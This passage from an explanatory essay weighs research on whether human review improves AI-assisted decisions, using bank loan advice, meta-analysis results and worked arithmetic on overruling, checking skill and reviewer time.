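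A company can choose the better of people and AI for each task only if it knows which is better. If it had to use the same arrangement for the reviews and the birds, its average accuracy would be 68 percent with people alone, 73 percent with AI alone and 79.5 percent with people helped by AI. The researchers chose these tasks to show a contrast, so we can infer little about other work from the averages. But they show why a company that can't measure both people and AI in advance can still reasonably combine them, even if the combination is less accurate than the better of the two on one task.

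The analyses also don't show that managers should let AI dominate. People nearly always had the final say in the 2024 analysis, so it compares human control with no collaboration. An arrangement in which the AI decides and a person assists might do better or worse. Managers could also divide the work with AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis were designed to give people and AI separate parts of a task, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labor did better on both comparisons, but the researchers warn that something else about those studies could be responsible.

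The update is also weaker because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so the comparison between combinations and the better of human or AI alone uses a small part of the evidence. Both analyses are uncertain enough that the change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't prove that combinations have become worse.

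Most of this evidence comes from weaker AI than managers can use now. The German bank's model dates from 2021, and the 2024 analysis covers papers only through mid-2023. Even the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear months or years after the experiments they report.

As an AI becomes more accurate, a manager who overrules it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a manager is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, she is right in about 60 percent of their disagreements. If the AI improves to 95 percent and her accuracy stays the same, she is right in only about 17 percent of them. A manager who learned to trust her own judgment over the older system's would usually be wrong to overrule the new one.

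### When human control is worth having

Human control can still improve on very accurate AI if the manager has information that the AI lacks. The German bankers had no such advantage, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used. In a normal meeting, a banker might learn that the borrower is about to lose his job. Suppose this happens in 10 percent of cases, and that in those cases the banker is right 90 percent of the time and the AI 40 percent. Her information then adds 5 percentage points to overall accuracy. But if she also overrules the AI in another 20 percent of cases, where she has no extra information and is right only 25 percent of the time, she lowers accuracy by 10 points, for a net loss of 5.

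Extra information improves decisions only if people can use it. In the experiment by Kornowicz and Thommes, participants had twice as many facts as the model but were still less accurate. A company that wants to justify human control by saying managers know things the AI doesn't should therefore ask them to record what those things are each time they overrule it, then check how those decisions turn out.

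Managers can also add value without extra information by catching the AI's mistakes, but this requires skill at checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical model, shows that two rational workers with almost equal checking skill may behave completely differently. In the earlier example, a review costs 1 unit, 30 percent of the AI's decisions are bad, and each bad one loses 10 units. Reviewing is worthwhile only if the manager catches more than a third of the bad decisions, so a manager who catches 34 percent should review everything and one who catches 32 percent should review nothing.

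Few managers know which side of such a line they are on. Companies can find out by planting errors in drafts, as Wiles and colleagues did. Even when managers thought the drafts came from an ordinary AI tool, they averaged only 48 out of 100 for accuracy, though they had just 20 minutes for five documents.

Time limits what even a skilled reviewer can do. If an AI makes 200 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong, and a manager has an hour to check them at two minutes each, she can check 30. If she picks them at random, she will see three mistakes on average, and if she catches half of those, 18 or 19 will get through. If the company can direct her to cases where mistakes are four times as common, she will see 12 and catch six. She could catch more by checking fewer cases more thoroughly, but only if the extra time helps her spot mistakes, and in Johnson's experiment with X-rays extra time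 did not make people more accurate. The legal duty to put competent people in charge of oversight will achieve little if they don't have enough time to do it.

Human control may also help by making the people affected more willing to accept the result. The bank's customers followed good advice more often and earned more when a banker was involved, although the bankers had not made the advice more accurate. This benefit may not carry over to hiring, because a rejected applicant cannot choose whether to follow the decision. An employer would have to check whether applicants complain less or are more willing to apply again when a manager has reviewed their case.

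If the bankers stopped reading the loan applications and just signed the AI's recommendations, customers would probably still find the advice reassuring, because they couldn't see that the human review had stopped.
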